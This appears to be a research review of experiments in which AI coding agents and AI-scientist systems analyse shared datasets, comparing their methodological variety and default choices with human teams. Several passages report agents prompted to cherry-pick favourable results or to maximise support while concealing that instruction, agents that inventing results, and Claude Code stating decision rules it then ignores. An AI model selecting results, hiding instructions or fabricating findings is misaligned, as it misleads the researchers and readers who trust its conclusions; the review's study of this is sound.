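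Every run received the same prompt and the data from the human study, but no analysis code. The agent first wrote a plan of up to 750 words without running anything. It then carried out the plan, listed its estimates and chose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support, or not testable. The prompt required the agent to cover all six policy areas in the survey, including jobs, housing and health care. It also stated that an earlier published study had found no general effect.

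Claude Code produced about three times as many estimates as Codex or the human teams. In all three groups, most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero (77% for Claude Code, 61% for Codex and 59% for the human teams). No agent specification matched a human one on all 174 yes-or-no choices that the researchers coded. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' methodological diversity and Claude Code exceeded it.

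#### Many specifications, but how different?

That conclusion depends heavily on the number of specifications, and an agent can produce many without much variety. With seven outcomes (six policy areas plus a combined scale) and three ways to measure immigration, applying one method to every combination already yields 21 specifications. The agents' plans implied 14 to 21 of these combinations, while the human plans implied 4 to 21, with an average of about 10. Claude Code then ran more than twice as many specifications as it had planned, up to 107 in a single run.

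Jaccard similarity, the share of options that two specifications have in common, is a better guide to variety because it doesn't change with volume alone.

| | Specifications | Median similarity within the group | Share with an exact duplicate | Largest set of duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 342 | about 0.45 | 32% | 3 |
| Claude Code | 1,058 | about 0.45 | 35% | 18 |
| Codex | 359 | 0.70 | 26% | 17 |

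Codex matched the human teams in the number of specifications, but its specifications varied much less in content. Human duplicates came in small sets, when separate teams happened to choose the same model. The agents' duplicates were concentrated in a few sets of 13 to 18, mostly because an agent repeated robustness checks on one preferred specification.

Claude Code's specifications, by contrast, varied as much as the human teams' did. This is the strongest evidence against the view that AI analysts are narrow, but it depends on how accurately Alizadeh and colleagues classified the agents' choices. They used the original study's classifications for the human teams, but for the agents they used software that searched the code and reports for certain text patterns, and they describe the results as approximations.

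Some of those results cannot be right. The automatic coding places 61% of Claude Code's specifications in runs that supported the hypothesis, but when the researchers coded the verdicts by hand, they found that only 2 of the 20 runs supported it. Those two runs could contain at most about a fifth of the specifications.

The coding of countries also looks doubtful. Thirteen countries, including France, Germany, Japan and Canada, each appear in exactly 61.2% of Claude Code's specifications, while the United States and Australia appear in 91.2%. The software probably missed the thirteen when a script selected countries by a rule or a numeric code instead of by name, since an agent studying rich democracies would seem to have little reason to leave them all out together so often.

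Such errors could have a large effect, because about forty of the coded choices record whether a particular country is in the sample. If the same specifications lack all thirteen countries, 47% of all pairs of Claude Code specifications differ on those thirteen choices. Claude Code may therefore be less varied than its median similarity suggests, but finding out how much less would require recoding the runs.

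The absence of exact matches between agents and people is weak evidence too, because the coded choices appear to include the statistics package. Every human specification used Stata, R or Mplus, and no Codex specification is recorded as using any of them. If so, a Codex specification could never match a human one exactly, however similar the analysis.

#### Varied methods with similar results

Claude Code's estimates varied less than its methods. Only 3.8% of its estimates were significantly positive, compared with 19.4% for the human teams. Its estimates also varied significantly less than the human teams' estimates on three of the seven outcomes (housing, health care and the combined scale). Codex differed significantly from the human teams on old-age support and the combined scale.

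Alizadeh and colleagues also tested how well 15 major choices explained the differences among estimates from the same run or team. These choices explained 22% of the variation for Codex, 2% for people and 1% for Claude Code. A Codex user can therefore trace part of the disagreement to specific choices. Claude Code's figure might be low because smaller details affected its estimates more, but errors in recording the choices would also lower it.

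### When the verdict changes and the estimates do not

Alizadeh and colleagues separate an analysis into two layers. The design layer contains the methodological choices, such as the sample, the measures and the statistical model. The verdict layer is the step from estimates to a conclusion. An analyst might decide in advance to declare the hypothesis supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Without such a rule, two analysts with identical estimates can reach opposite verdicts. In the original human study, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

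The researchers tested each layer by changing the prompt. One prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate barely moved for either agent. Support verdicts rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, increases that could easily be due to chance. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the stated belief changed the mix of methods the agents used, but no shift in an individual choice was statistically detectable, so the change could be ordinary variation between two sets of 20 runs.

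In a more direct prompt, the agents were instructed to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fit the hypothesis. Claude Code's support verdicts rose from 2 of 20 runs to 18, but its share of significantly negative estimates rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex's support verdicts rose only from 3 to 5.

The unchanged estimates are less surprising given that the agents listed all their specifications. An instruction to select favorable results changes which specifications they emphasize, but not necessarily which ones they run. The finding still matters for anyone who reads only an agent's conclusion.

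Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules, because fewer of Claude Code's plans stated one. Their counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation:

| Claude Code runs that declared support | Neutral prompt | Prompt to select favorable results |
|---|---|---|
| Plan stated a decision rule | 0 of 11 | at least 6 of 8 |
| Plan stated no rule | 2 of 9 | at least 10 of 12 |
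| All runs | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The two minimums in the last column follow from the totals. Most runs with a rule also declared support, so writing a rule into the plan did not prevent that verdict. Conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2, which suggests that Claude Code often wrote a rule and then did not apply it.

### Changing the model and the persona

A larger experiment varied both models and prompts on purpose. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had agents carry out 4,946 analyses of three questions:

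- whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin, using the data from the 29-team human study
- whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, using data from a randomized trial
- whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely, using American election surveys

The agents ran on two Claude models and two Qwen models, all at a temperature of 1.0. Each run used one of five personas, which were prompt descriptions of the analyst's attitude. The mildest three were neutral, skeptical of the hypothesis and enthusiastic about it. The fourth included an instruction to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence in favor of the hypothesis. The fifth added that the main goal was to maximize this evidence by whatever means, and that the agent should not mention this instruction in its report.

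Bertran and colleagues specified the quantity that every agent had to estimate, which for the soccer data was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card. The agents therefore could not differ over what to measure, as the finance agents had when some used dollars and others used shares. Any remaining disagreement had to come from decisions such as which variables to control for, how to treat missing data and how to calculate standard errors.

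#### Screening out bad analyses

In pilot runs, some agents had invented results, and others had repeated published findings from memory. The researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the full transcript of every run and reject invalid analyses. It accepted 3,303 of them, or 67%. The rejection rate depended heavily on the persona:

| Persona | Runs rejected |
|---|---|
| Skeptical | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
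| Enthusiastic | 22% |
| Searches for support | 53% |
| Maximizes support | 57% |

The rejection rate also depended on the model. With the neutral persona, the auditor rejected 5% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29% of those by Qwen3 Coder. Sonnet may have done better work, but the auditor was also judging analyses by its own model. The researchers acknowledge that how to evaluate such auditors remains an open question.

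#### How far the prompt moves the conclusion

Analyses that passed the screening still contradicted one another. On the television news question, accepted estimates ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the persona that maximizes support than with the skeptical one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 points for programming. Support rates also differed between models given the same persona, especially on the programming and soccer questions.

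The skeptical and enthusiastic personas differed only modestly. Telling an agent what to expect had little effect, but telling it to search for support had a large effect. Alizadeh and colleagues found the same contrast in Claude Code. Screening reduced the effect of the two support-seeking personas but did not eliminate it, so the auditor rated some of their analyses as sound.

Bertran and colleagues conclude that AI analysts reproduce the spread seen among human teams. The experiment shows that AI analysts can reach opposite conclusions, but it offers little basis for saying that they vary as much as people. The human teams in the soccer study reported odds ratios, while the AI analysts reported differences in probability, and the researchers do not put the two spreads on a common scale. The other two questions have no matching group of human teams. Bertran and colleagues also say that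 the overlap between the AI analysts' multiverse and the human one is still unknown.

In a smaller test, the researchers gave agents the written specification of one human team that had analyzed the soccer data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. At least for this specification, the decisions the team left unstated made little difference to the result.

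Balaji and colleagues later mapped 204 of the soccer analyses and found that the reports left out 7% to 9% of the decisions in the code. They caution that the rate roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model read the analyses.

#### Human results outside the agents' range

Giving agents varied personas does not guarantee that they will cover the range of human results. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers also gave agents personas that were for, against or neutral toward a hypothesis. The agents logged every specification they considered, and the researchers kept those that passed a review of the methods. In one analysis, the results reported by human analysts were concentrated in the tails of the agents' distribution.

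If people and agents drew from the same distribution, about 5% of human results should fall outside the middle 95% of the agents' results. A larger share could mean that the agents missed reasonable methods. It could also mean that the human analysts tried many specifications and reported the striking ones, since only the agents' logs include every specification tried. According to Balaji and colleagues, the agents' prompts also gave example specifications that varied along seven fixed dimensions, which may have limited what the agents tried.

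### Repeating exactly the same prompt

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tested how much results vary when the setup stays the same. They used 12 years of public appointment records from the Canadian province of New Brunswick, covering 3,718 appointments. A model had to combine the files, identify reappointments, calculate a reappointment rate for each department and year, regress that rate on the number of appointments, and draw a chart.

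The study tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at four temperatures from 0 to 1. In half of the attempts, the model received all five steps in one prompt and wrote one program. In the other half, it received a separate prompt for each step. There were ten attempts at each of the 48 combinations of model, temperature and prompting method, or 480 in total. GPT-5-mini does not allow a custom temperature, so it always ran at 1. The models wrote code without seeing its output, so they could not use the output to find and fix problems.

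Results differed between identical attempts, even at a temperature of zero. Tiny numerical differences in the computation can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks, and every later token is then generated from different preceding text.

The estimated slopes fell into distinct clusters, which Cui and Alexander trace to how the programs prepared the data. Some programs skipped files or read the years differently. Others sorted tied records differently and so counted a different appointment as a person's first. Missing department names, which affect 1.5% of records, also mattered. Pandas, a widely used Python library for data analysis, drops these records when grouping by department unless the programmer changes a setting, so one program may drop them while another treats them as an additional department.

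These differences rarely changed the statistical conclusion. Most attempts found no significant relationship, as the researchers' own analysis did, and only a few single-prompt attempts could have led someone to report one. Some slopes were positive and others negative, but this can easily happen when the relationship is close to zero.

The study also provides little evidence about variety in methods, because the prompt prescribed the regression. The variation it found came from steps most analysts would consider routine. The models were compared with only one human analysis, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have differed more or less than the models.

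### Which explanations hold up?

The studies differ in so many ways that their headline results are hard to compare directly.

| Study | Varied on purpose | Estimates per run | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Xiao | Model | One per question | 164 teams, different data |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Agent, and prompt in separate tests | 53 for Claude Code, 18 for Codex, on average | 20 teams, same question |
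| Bertran and colleagues | Model and persona | One main estimate | 29 teams for one question, on a different scale |
| Cui and Alexander | Model, temperature and prompt format | One regression | One analysis |

#### Spread of results and spread of choices

Results can vary widely even when methods do not, as the finance agents' estimates of trading volume showed. Claude Code showed the opposite pattern on immigration, using many specifications but getting fairly similar results. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiment could therefore have disagreed even if they chose from a narrow range of methods. In the soccer analyses, Balaji and colleagues found only 17 forks that were both common and contested, even though the runs used five personas.

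This largely resolves the apparent conflict over whether AI analysts disagree. Gao and Xiao cite both Bertran and colleagues and Cui and Alexander to support their finding that AI analysts produce nonstandard errors. Gao and Xiao also report that their agents considered fewer options than people did.

Measuring the spread between analysts against the standard error can add to the confusion. In Gao and Xiao's data, the spread between agents ranged from 0.6 to 15 times a typical agent's standard error. Their agents had billions of trading records, so standard errors could be very small, and minor differences in method could look large beside them. In the immigration data, the number of countries limits precision, so the same relative difference in method would look smaller beside the standard error.

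#### Deliberate variation

Combining runs from different prompts also raises disagreement. Suppose 20% of runs with a skeptical persona support a hypothesis, compared with 86% of runs with a support-seeking one. Two runs with the same persona would disagree 28% of the time on average. Two runs from the combined set would disagree about 50% of the time, close to the maximum for a yes-or-no conclusion. Someone who uses one model with one prompt would see the lower rate.

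This explains some of the variety in Bertran and colleagues' experiment. It also applies to the finance agents, since Gao and Xiao found significant differences between their two Claude models on all six questions. But it can't explain why Claude Code varied so much on immigration, because those 20 runs used the same model and the same neutral prompt. It also can't explain why identical attempts differed in Cui and Alexander's experiment.

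#### Variety within a run and between runs

A run that reports 50 specifications can cover a wide range even if the next run reports the same 50. For example, if two runs each apply the same method to the same six outcomes and two measures of immigration, they have made the same choices and report the same 12 specifications. Yet a specification picked at random from one run will differ from one picked at random from the other 11 times out of 12.

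This inflates any count of distinct specifications, but it probably does not explain Claude Code's median similarity. Judging from the number of specifications per run, about 94% of the pairs used to calculate that median come from different runs. Two specifications that differ only in the outcome and the immigration measure would also be highly similar, because they would share most of their other options.

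Another weakness of the median is that it gives more weight to long runs. The run with 107 specifications is involved in nearly a fifth of all pairs, about twice its share if every run were the same length. Comparing only the main specification from each run would match the finance experiments more closely. There is some sign that the main specifications were more uniform, since Claude Code's plans typically entered the immigration measures in the main model one way and Codex's plans did the opposite.

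#### Errors counted as variety

Some of the differences come from mistakes. Bertran and colleagues' auditor rejected more than a fifth of the runs even for the mildest personas. But removing those runs changed the support rates for these personas only slightly, so the errors the auditor caught do not explain most of the disagreement.

Less obvious errors are harder to separate from legitimate choices. In a second experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, agents tried to reproduce 72 published estimates from the earlier immigration study. Given the description of the methods but not the code, Claude Code matched the sign and significance of 69% of the estimates and Codex did so for 78%, but they almost never matched the exact numbers. With the original code, both agents reproduced the published numbers.

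The researchers traced much of the gap to four decisions that the published study had not documented. One was how to code self-employment for people outside the labor force, which reasonable analysts could do differently. Another was how to handle the value 999,996, which marked a missing answer about household income. Treating that value as a real income would be a mistake, but it would count as another analytic approach in a comparison of estimates.

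#### A more open question

The task probably also matters. The wording of the finance task may have favored one trend model, while the immigration question left analysts to choose which countries and survey years to include and how to combine the outcomes. Human teams also varied a lot on the immigration question, so the agents' greater variety there doesn't necessarily mean that they are as varied as people in general.

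None of the experiments ran the same agent on both tasks. On the immigration question, Claude Code ran on a newer model than the Claude agents in the finance experiment, and at its highest effort setting. Claude Code's greater variety could therefore come from the more open question, the newer model, the extra effort, or any errors in classifying its choices.

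## Which analytic choices do models reliably favor?

Models from different companies share a few strong defaults, mainly in how they estimate trends and how little they clean data. Many other preferences are specific to one model, and some appear only with a particular task or prompt.

The table lists some of the clearest cases. The finance figures for people and GPT-5.2 come from the futures experiment by Huang, Menkveld and Yu, and those for Claude and Codex come from Gao and Xiao's SPY study. No human teams analyzed the SPY data, so the human finance figures are only a rough baseline for Claude and Codex. The immigration figures come from Alizadeh and colleagues, who compared 20 runs of each agent with 20 human teams.

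| Where the default appears | Choice | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vendors | Fit a trend line | GPT-5.2 100%, Claude 100% | 36% |
| Two vendors | Leave outliers untreated | GPT-5.2 100%, Claude 85% | 66% |
| Two vendors | Plan to compare sources of immigration data | Claude Code 100%, Codex 100% | 0% |
| Two vendors | Avoid multilevel models | Claude Code 95%, Codex 100% | 75% |
| Some models | Measure efficiency by autocorrelation | Sonnet 4.6 87%, Codex 71%, GPT-5.2 29%, Opus 4.6 0% | 37% |
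| Some models | Count trading volume in shares | Codex 97%, Claude 40% | no data |
| Some models | Enter two immigration measures together | Claude Code in its main model, Codex only as a check | 0% |
| One task | Sample less often than daily | GPT-5.2 99%, Claude 14% | 68% |
| One task | Compare daily with monthly returns | GPT-5.2 67% | 10% |

### Trend lines and untouched data

Models most reliably choose to fit a trend line, as every GPT-5.2 run and every Claude agent did. Most human teams averaged relative changes instead, and on the efficiency question 6% averaged differences in logarithms. On all six questions in the futures experiment, GPT-5.2 used a trend line 64 or 65 percentage points more often than people did.

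A model may still have a small chance of choosing an option that never appears in its runs. If the option is absent from n independent runs, its true rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. That limit is about 2% for 158 runs and 15% for 20 runs, so the finance experiments give much firmer evidence that an option is rare than the immigration experiment does.

GPT-5.2 also rarely removed or adjusted data. On the efficiency question, 24% of human teams dropped trades near the opening and closing of the market, and 34% either removed outliers or capped their values. No GPT-5.2 run did either. One run excluded certain days, such as those in the weeks when futures contracts settle, as did 16% of human teams.

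The instructions may have contributed, since they described the data as clean, meaning that every file had the same format. Human teams read the same description, but they could also open the files and find problems.

The Claude agents could open their files too, and a few treated outliers, but they were more uniform in other ways. All 150 used only regular trading hours, and 97% analyzed every trade instead of a sample. About 80% adjusted their standard errors for correlation between nearby periods, but they chose very different settings for this adjustment, covering anywhere from 2 to 252 periods.

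### Why avoiding relative changes removes a bias

Averaging relative changes can make random ups and downs look like a rise, as in the earlier example of a measure alternating between 1 and 2. The size of this false rise depends on how noisy the readings are and how often the analyst takes them.

Suppose the true level is constant and each reading has an independent random error. If the error in the logarithm of each reading follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the expected ratio of one reading to the previous one is exp(s²). With n readings a year, the average relative change, multiplied up to a full year, gives:

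apparent growth per year = n × (exp(s²) − 1)

The table shows the false growth for different levels of noise:

| Typical error in a reading | Yearly readings | Monthly readings | Daily readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 3% | 63% |
| 10% | 1% | 12% | 251% |
| 20% | 4% | 49% | 1,020% |

A trend line fitted to the same readings has an expected slope of zero, because the errors are as likely to push it up as down. Averaging differences in logarithms also avoids the bias, but all the readings except the first and last cancel out, so the result depends only on those two and can be imprecise.

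Relative change has a different problem when a measure can cross zero. A move from 0.01 to −0.02 is a relative change of −300%, and the move back to 0.01 is −150%. Every crossing counts as a steep fall, even when the measure rises.

These two problems would produce errors in opposite directions, and the human results roughly fit that pattern. Clients' share of trading volume can't be negative, and a tenth of Huang, Menkveld and Yu's projected human results for this share showed growth of 144% a year or more. A share that started at 1% and grew that fast would pass 100% within six years. Clients' trading revenue can be negative, and a tenth of the results for revenue showed declines of more than 5 million percent a year. GPT-5.2's most extreme result for revenue was a 25% decline.

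The researchers' own explanation, that compounding understates long-run growth, depends on how two successive ratios M₁ and M₂ are related:

E(M₁ × M₂) = E(M₁) × E(M₂) + Cov(M₁, M₂)

The explanation holds when the covariance is positive, meaning that large rises tend to follow large rises. Random errors make the covariance negative, because a lower reading usually follows an unusually high one. Trend lines avoid the problem in both cases.

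If trading costs dropped suddenly after a rule change and then stayed flat, a straight trend line would show a gradual decline. When every run fits a straight line, comparing the runs' estimates won't reveal that mistake.

### Preferences that differ between models

Gao and Xiao describe the differences between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as "empirical styles." The gaps are large:

| Choice | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
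|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: use logarithms | 4% | 64% |
| Realized spread: use logarithms | 1% | 38% |
| Volatility: use logarithms | 31% | 88% |
| Price impact: use logarithms | 51% | 40% |
| Realized spread: give larger trades more weight | 20% | 76% |
| Volume: count dollars | 50% | 80% |
| Price impact: use the Amihud ratio | 47% | 26% |
| Sample monthly | 6% | 28% |

The Amihud ratio measures how far the price moves for each dollar traded. The most common alternative is to measure how far the price moves after individual trades.

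Each model's "style" depends on the question. Opus used logarithms much more often than Sonnet for efficiency and volatility, but slightly less often for price impact.

The company behind a model doesn't reliably predict its choices either. Sonnet and Opus come from the same company and generation but made opposite choices on efficiency. Of Gao and Xiao's 35 Codex agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex models, 25 chose autocorrelation and nine chose the variance ratio. In the futures experiment, GPT-5.2 nearly reversed that split, choosing the variance ratio in 71% of runs. The Codex models are coding versions, and they could explore the data while GPT-5.2 could not, so the reversal has several possible causes.

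The vendors differed more clearly in how their agents measured volume in the SPY experiment. Nearly all the Codex agents counted shares, while Opus usually counted dollars and Sonnet split evenly between the two. The difference was again less clear in the futures experiment, where GPT-5.2 split almost evenly between contracts, the nearest equivalent to shares, and euros.

#### Models of survey answers

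The agents in the immigration experiment also differed clearly in which regression methods they used. Codex used ordinary least squares, the standard form of linear regression, in 95% of runs and never used logistic regression, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes. Claude Code used each method in 70% of runs.

Alizadeh and colleagues counted a run as using a method if at least one of its specifications did. Claude Code ran many more specifications, so it had more chances to use both methods, which could partly explain its wider range.

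Both agents rarely used multilevel models, which account for the grouping of survey respondents, here by country and year. Five of the 20 human teams used one, compared with one Claude Code run and no Codex runs. These counts are small, but Claude Code's is more notable because it ran extra specifications.

The agents planned two checks that none of the human teams' plans mentioned. Every agent plan included a comparison of different sources of immigration data, and Claude Code planned to repeat its analysis with one country left out at a time in 90% of runs, compared with 25% for Codex. However, the human teams ran more specifications than they had planned, so they may have done some checks that their plans left out.

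#### One immigration measure or two

The agents also differed in how they handled the two main measures of immigration, the "stock" of immigrants already living in a country and the "flow" of people arriving. Claude Code usually entered both in its main model to estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant. Codex entered them separately because they are correlated, which can make their individual effects hard to estimate.

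These models answer different questions. If b₁ is the effect of the stock with the flow held constant, and b₂ is the effect of the flow with the stock held constant, a model that leaves out the flow estimates:

coefficient on the stock = b₁ + d × b₂

Here d is the average difference in the flow between countries whose stocks differ by one unit. Suppose b₁ is −0.02, b₂ is 0.03 and d is 0.5. The joint model would estimate the stock's effect as −0.02, and the separate model as −0.005. A reader could mistake this difference for a disagreement about the data.

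None of the 342 human specifications entered both the stock and the flow as main variables. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that human practice did not include Claude Code's default, which is to enter both. They may be right, but the data place every human specification in one of three groups, focused on the stock (56.7%), the flow (41.4%) or the change in the flow (1.9%). If the original coders had to assign each estimate to one measure, a joint model could not have appeared in the data.

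### Defaults that come from the task or prompt

The agents' sampling frequency varied greatly between the finance experiments. The Claude agents used daily values 86% of the time. GPT-5.2 used them in 1% of runs for efficiency and 3% for clients' share of volume, compared with 32% and 37% of human teams.

GPT-5.2's prompt probably contributed to this, because it included instructions to process the data files month by month and not to combine them. On five of the six questions, GPT-5.2 used monthly values 61 or 62 percentage points more often than people did. On the sixth, efficiency, 75% of runs used annual values. Annual values were probably justified in most of those runs, because 67% of all runs measured efficiency by comparing daily with monthly returns, which requires more than one month of data.

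The trend line is harder to attribute to the prompt. The task in both experiments was to find an average yearly change, which may have encouraged regression. But GPT-5.2's prompt also included an example of relative change, in which a measure rising from 1 in the first year to 2 in the second had changed by +100%, yet no run averaged relative changes. Neither experiment compared wordings, so the size of any wording effect is unknown.

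#### Which countries to include

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that both agents chose from a narrower range of country samples than people did:

| Sample used at least once | Claude Code | Codex | Human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 13 countries in an earlier study | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Countries in Eastern Europe | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| All available countries | 10% | 5% | 15% |

Each group had only 20 runs or teams, so five percentage points is one run or team. Codex and the human teams therefore differed by only one in how many used the 13-country sample. The evidence is somewhat stronger for Claude Code, which used wider samples less often even though it ran more specifications. These figures depend on automated coding that seems to have missed some countries in Claude Code's scripts.

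The task may also have encouraged the 13-country sample. The prompt mentioned the earlier study, and the agents could search the web for it. An agent that copied the study's sample might choose differently if the prompt didn't mention it. The agents were also broader than people in their use of the 1996 and 2016 surveys. Every run used both, while 90% of human teams used the 1996 survey and 80% used the 2016 survey.

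#### Changing the framing

Defaults can also shift when the prompt describes the same task differently. When Alizadeh and colleagues instructed the agents to select results that fit the hypothesis, Claude Code's use of ordinary least squares in its specifications fell from 59.9% to 21.6%. Its use of two-way fixed effects, which give each country and each year its own baseline, fell from 66.6% to 45.3%, while Codex's rose from 36.2% to 55.9%. Across 193 coded choices, the changes in the two agents were almost uncorrelated (−0.06).

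Some of these changes could be due to chance. Claude Code used ordinary least squares 24 points less often under a milder prompt that only gave it a belief about immigration, but with 20 runs, the researchers could not distinguish that drop from ordinary variation between runs.

### How long do defaults last?

Model updates changed some defaults and left others almost untouched. Subtracting the GPT-5.2 runs from Huang, Menkveld and Yu's pooled OpenAI results gives the combined figures for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on the efficiency question:

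| Choice | Human teams | Three older models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the variance ratio | 63% | 71% | 71% |
| Compare daily with monthly returns | 10% | 65% | 67% |
| Sample annually | 45% | 69% | 75% |
| Leave outliers untreated | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Fit a trend line | 36% | 62% | 100% |
| Average relative changes | 58% | 37% | 0% |

The older models' figures are combined, so it is unclear whether the move to trend lines was gradual or happened with one release. A default that appears in every run of one model may be absent from the next model.

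#### Asking models which options are valid

Gao and Xiao studied more recent models, though they measured how the models rated analytic options instead of which ones they chose. In their review of ten management papers, agents running on Claude Opus 5 listed and rated the possible analytic choices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then repeated the process without seeing those answers.

The two models agreed on 221 of 334 matched options (66%). Agreement was 74% for technical choices, such as the type of statistical model and the time window, and 60% for choices about what to measure and which cases to include. Models from different vendors may therefore be more alike in how they estimate than in how they define the question. The gap is modest, and agreement ranged from 45% to 88% across papers.

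The models disagreed most about how to test for statistical significance. For one paper that used random assignment, Claude chose a test that repeats the assignment many times and checks how often chance alone produces an effect as large as the observed one. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a bootstrap, which simulates new datasets by randomly reweighting the errors of whole groups. None of Claude's specifications supported the published conclusion, while 38% of GPT-5.6 Sol's did. The two sets of specifications were not identical, so the choice of test may not explain the whole difference.

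For a different paper, the models did agree that standard errors should treat people who were assigned to a treatment together as one group. GPT-6 Astra, a still newer model, reached the same conclusion. Gao and Xiao see this as a sign that models agree when textbooks have a settled answer. But their prompts included a scoring guide that ruled out smaller groups, so the agreement may show only that the models followed instructions.

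### Machine-learning and alignment experiments

All of these figures come from statistical analyses of existing data. None of the experiments measured models' default choices in machine-learning research, such as the algorithm, performance metric, baselines and number of random seeds. They also did not cover alignment experiments, where an agent might have to choose which models to test, which prompts to use and how to grade the answers.

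The experiments offer only a little evidence about software preferences. GPT-5.2 had to write Python, and its prompt named several common libraries, so its choices aren't evidence of a preference. GPT-5.6 Sol could use either free software or Stata, a commercial statistics program, when it reviewed the ten papers, most of which came with Stata code. It chose Stata to reproduce five of the ten papers but for only two of the ten larger sets of alternative analyses. This small sample suggests that the preferred software depends on the task.

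Claude Code's immigration scripts set a random seed, which lets other people reproduce any step that involves chance. This does not show how many seeds an agent would try in machine learning, where researchers also need to train a model with several seeds to find out whether an improvement was luck.

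## How do AI-scientist systems behave when they run whole studies?

AI-scientist systems tend to settle on a few kinds of approach, and giving them more freedom doesn't reliably widen the range. In one experiment, parallel agents kept to more distinct approaches and made faster progress when researchers gave each one a different starting direction.

A typical system works in a loop. It proposes an idea, searches the literature to check that the idea is new, writes and runs code to test it, writes a paper, and has a language model review the paper. Some systems also keep an archive of past ideas and use it when proposing the next one.

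Narrowing can occur at any of these steps. The variety of the initial ideas limits what the system can explore later, as *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification* notes. A novelty check can let near-copies through, and coding failures can eliminate the more ambitious ideas. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a pipeline of six agents whose recurring failures included a bias toward training data and "implementation drift under pressure." If agents replace difficult designs with familiar ones, two different proposals can end up as the same experiment.

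### Fifty ideas from one system

The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and academic collaborators, was the first system to run whole studies in machine learning. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the system a small working program and one or two example ideas, then had a model generate about 50 more ideas. Each prompt contained all the earlier ideas and an instruction to explain how the new one differed from them.

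Lu and colleagues also meant the archive to include reviews of finished papers, so that later ideas could build on earlier results, but to save time they generated the ideas without waiting for those reviews. The model therefore had access to its earlier proposals but not to their results.

Lu and colleagues published the list of ideas from one run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The topic was grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has learned its training examples. Several later ideas closely resemble earlier ones:

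| Earlier idea | Later idea | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| 8: curriculum learning | 39: adaptive curriculum learning | Train on easy examples first |
| 10: task complexity | 40: task structure | Relate grokking to the difficulty of the task |
| 16: sparse subnetworks | 20: lottery tickets | Remove small weights and retrain what is left |
| 19: critical periods | 32: critical learning periods | Raise the learning rate for 100 steps at various times |

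Most ideas on the list change one ingredient of training and measure how soon grokking occurs. The task encouraged this similarity, because every idea had to work with the same small program and no additional datasets. The ideas are not exact duplicates, though. Idea 32, for example, adds a comparison of three model sizes.

The novelty check did not prevent this repetition, because it compared each idea with published papers, not the system's own list. It passed idea 16 and rejected idea 20, probably because "lottery tickets" is the established name for such subnetworks and easy to search for. Both ideas about critical periods passed. Claude's interest ratings were little help in choosing between ideas, since it gave 40 of the first 42 it generated a 9 out of 10.

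Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their system often produced very similar ideas "across different runs and even models." An archive of earlier ideas can't prevent this if each run starts a new archive. Two of the four generated papers they highlight on diffusion models split the network into two branches. Diffusion models generate data by gradually removing noise.

Coding failures eliminated many more ideas than the novelty check did. Of 51 ideas about grokking in the Claude run, 47 passed the check and 25 became finished papers. With GPT-4o, all 51 passed and 13 became papers. The surviving ideas could be more alike than the original set if easy ideas are more likely to survive, but these counts don't measure similarity.

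The models from 2024 are long out of date, but *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) ran The AI Scientist's idea stage on GPT-5.4 and found its ideas the least original of any system tested. The idea stages of complete AI-scientist systems did produce the most feasible ideas, though. The paper also introduces a competing system, and it measured originality rather than variety.

### When similar ideas fail together

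A narrow set of ideas is especially harmful when they all fail for the same reason. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, studied this with MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the machine-learning site Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entries.

The researchers collected 11,000 attempts by agents running on six models. An agent began each task with up to five ideas, and the researchers recorded the architecture each idea would use, such as decision trees or a convolutional network. Agents whose choices had higher entropy tended to win more medals, with a correlation of 0.57.

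Each data point covered one agent's choices across all 75 tasks. An agent could therefore have high entropy even if it considered only one architecture per task, as long as the architecture varied between tasks. The researchers also counted the different architectures among an agent's starting ideas for each task, which avoids this problem. This count averaged 3.5 for the three stronger models and 2.8 for the three weaker ones, and it also correlated with medals.

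Better models may be both more varied and better at coding. The results fell into two clusters, with three OpenAI models in the stronger one, so differences between models could explain much of the correlation. The software around the model also affected variety. With OpenAI's o3, the two most common architectures made up 70% of the starting ideas in one agent framework, while the four most common made up 68% in another.

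To test whether variety itself helps, Audran-Reiss and colleagues deliberately reduced it. They ran DeepSeek R1 on 22 of the tasks, ten times each, with two search methods. Greedy search keeps improving the best solution so far, while Monte Carlo tree search also returns to less promising ones. The normal prompts encouraged different ideas and showed the agent its earlier ones. When the researchers instead asked for ideas similar to the earlier ones, the share of tasks with at most two architectures among the first five ideas rose from 40% to 70%.

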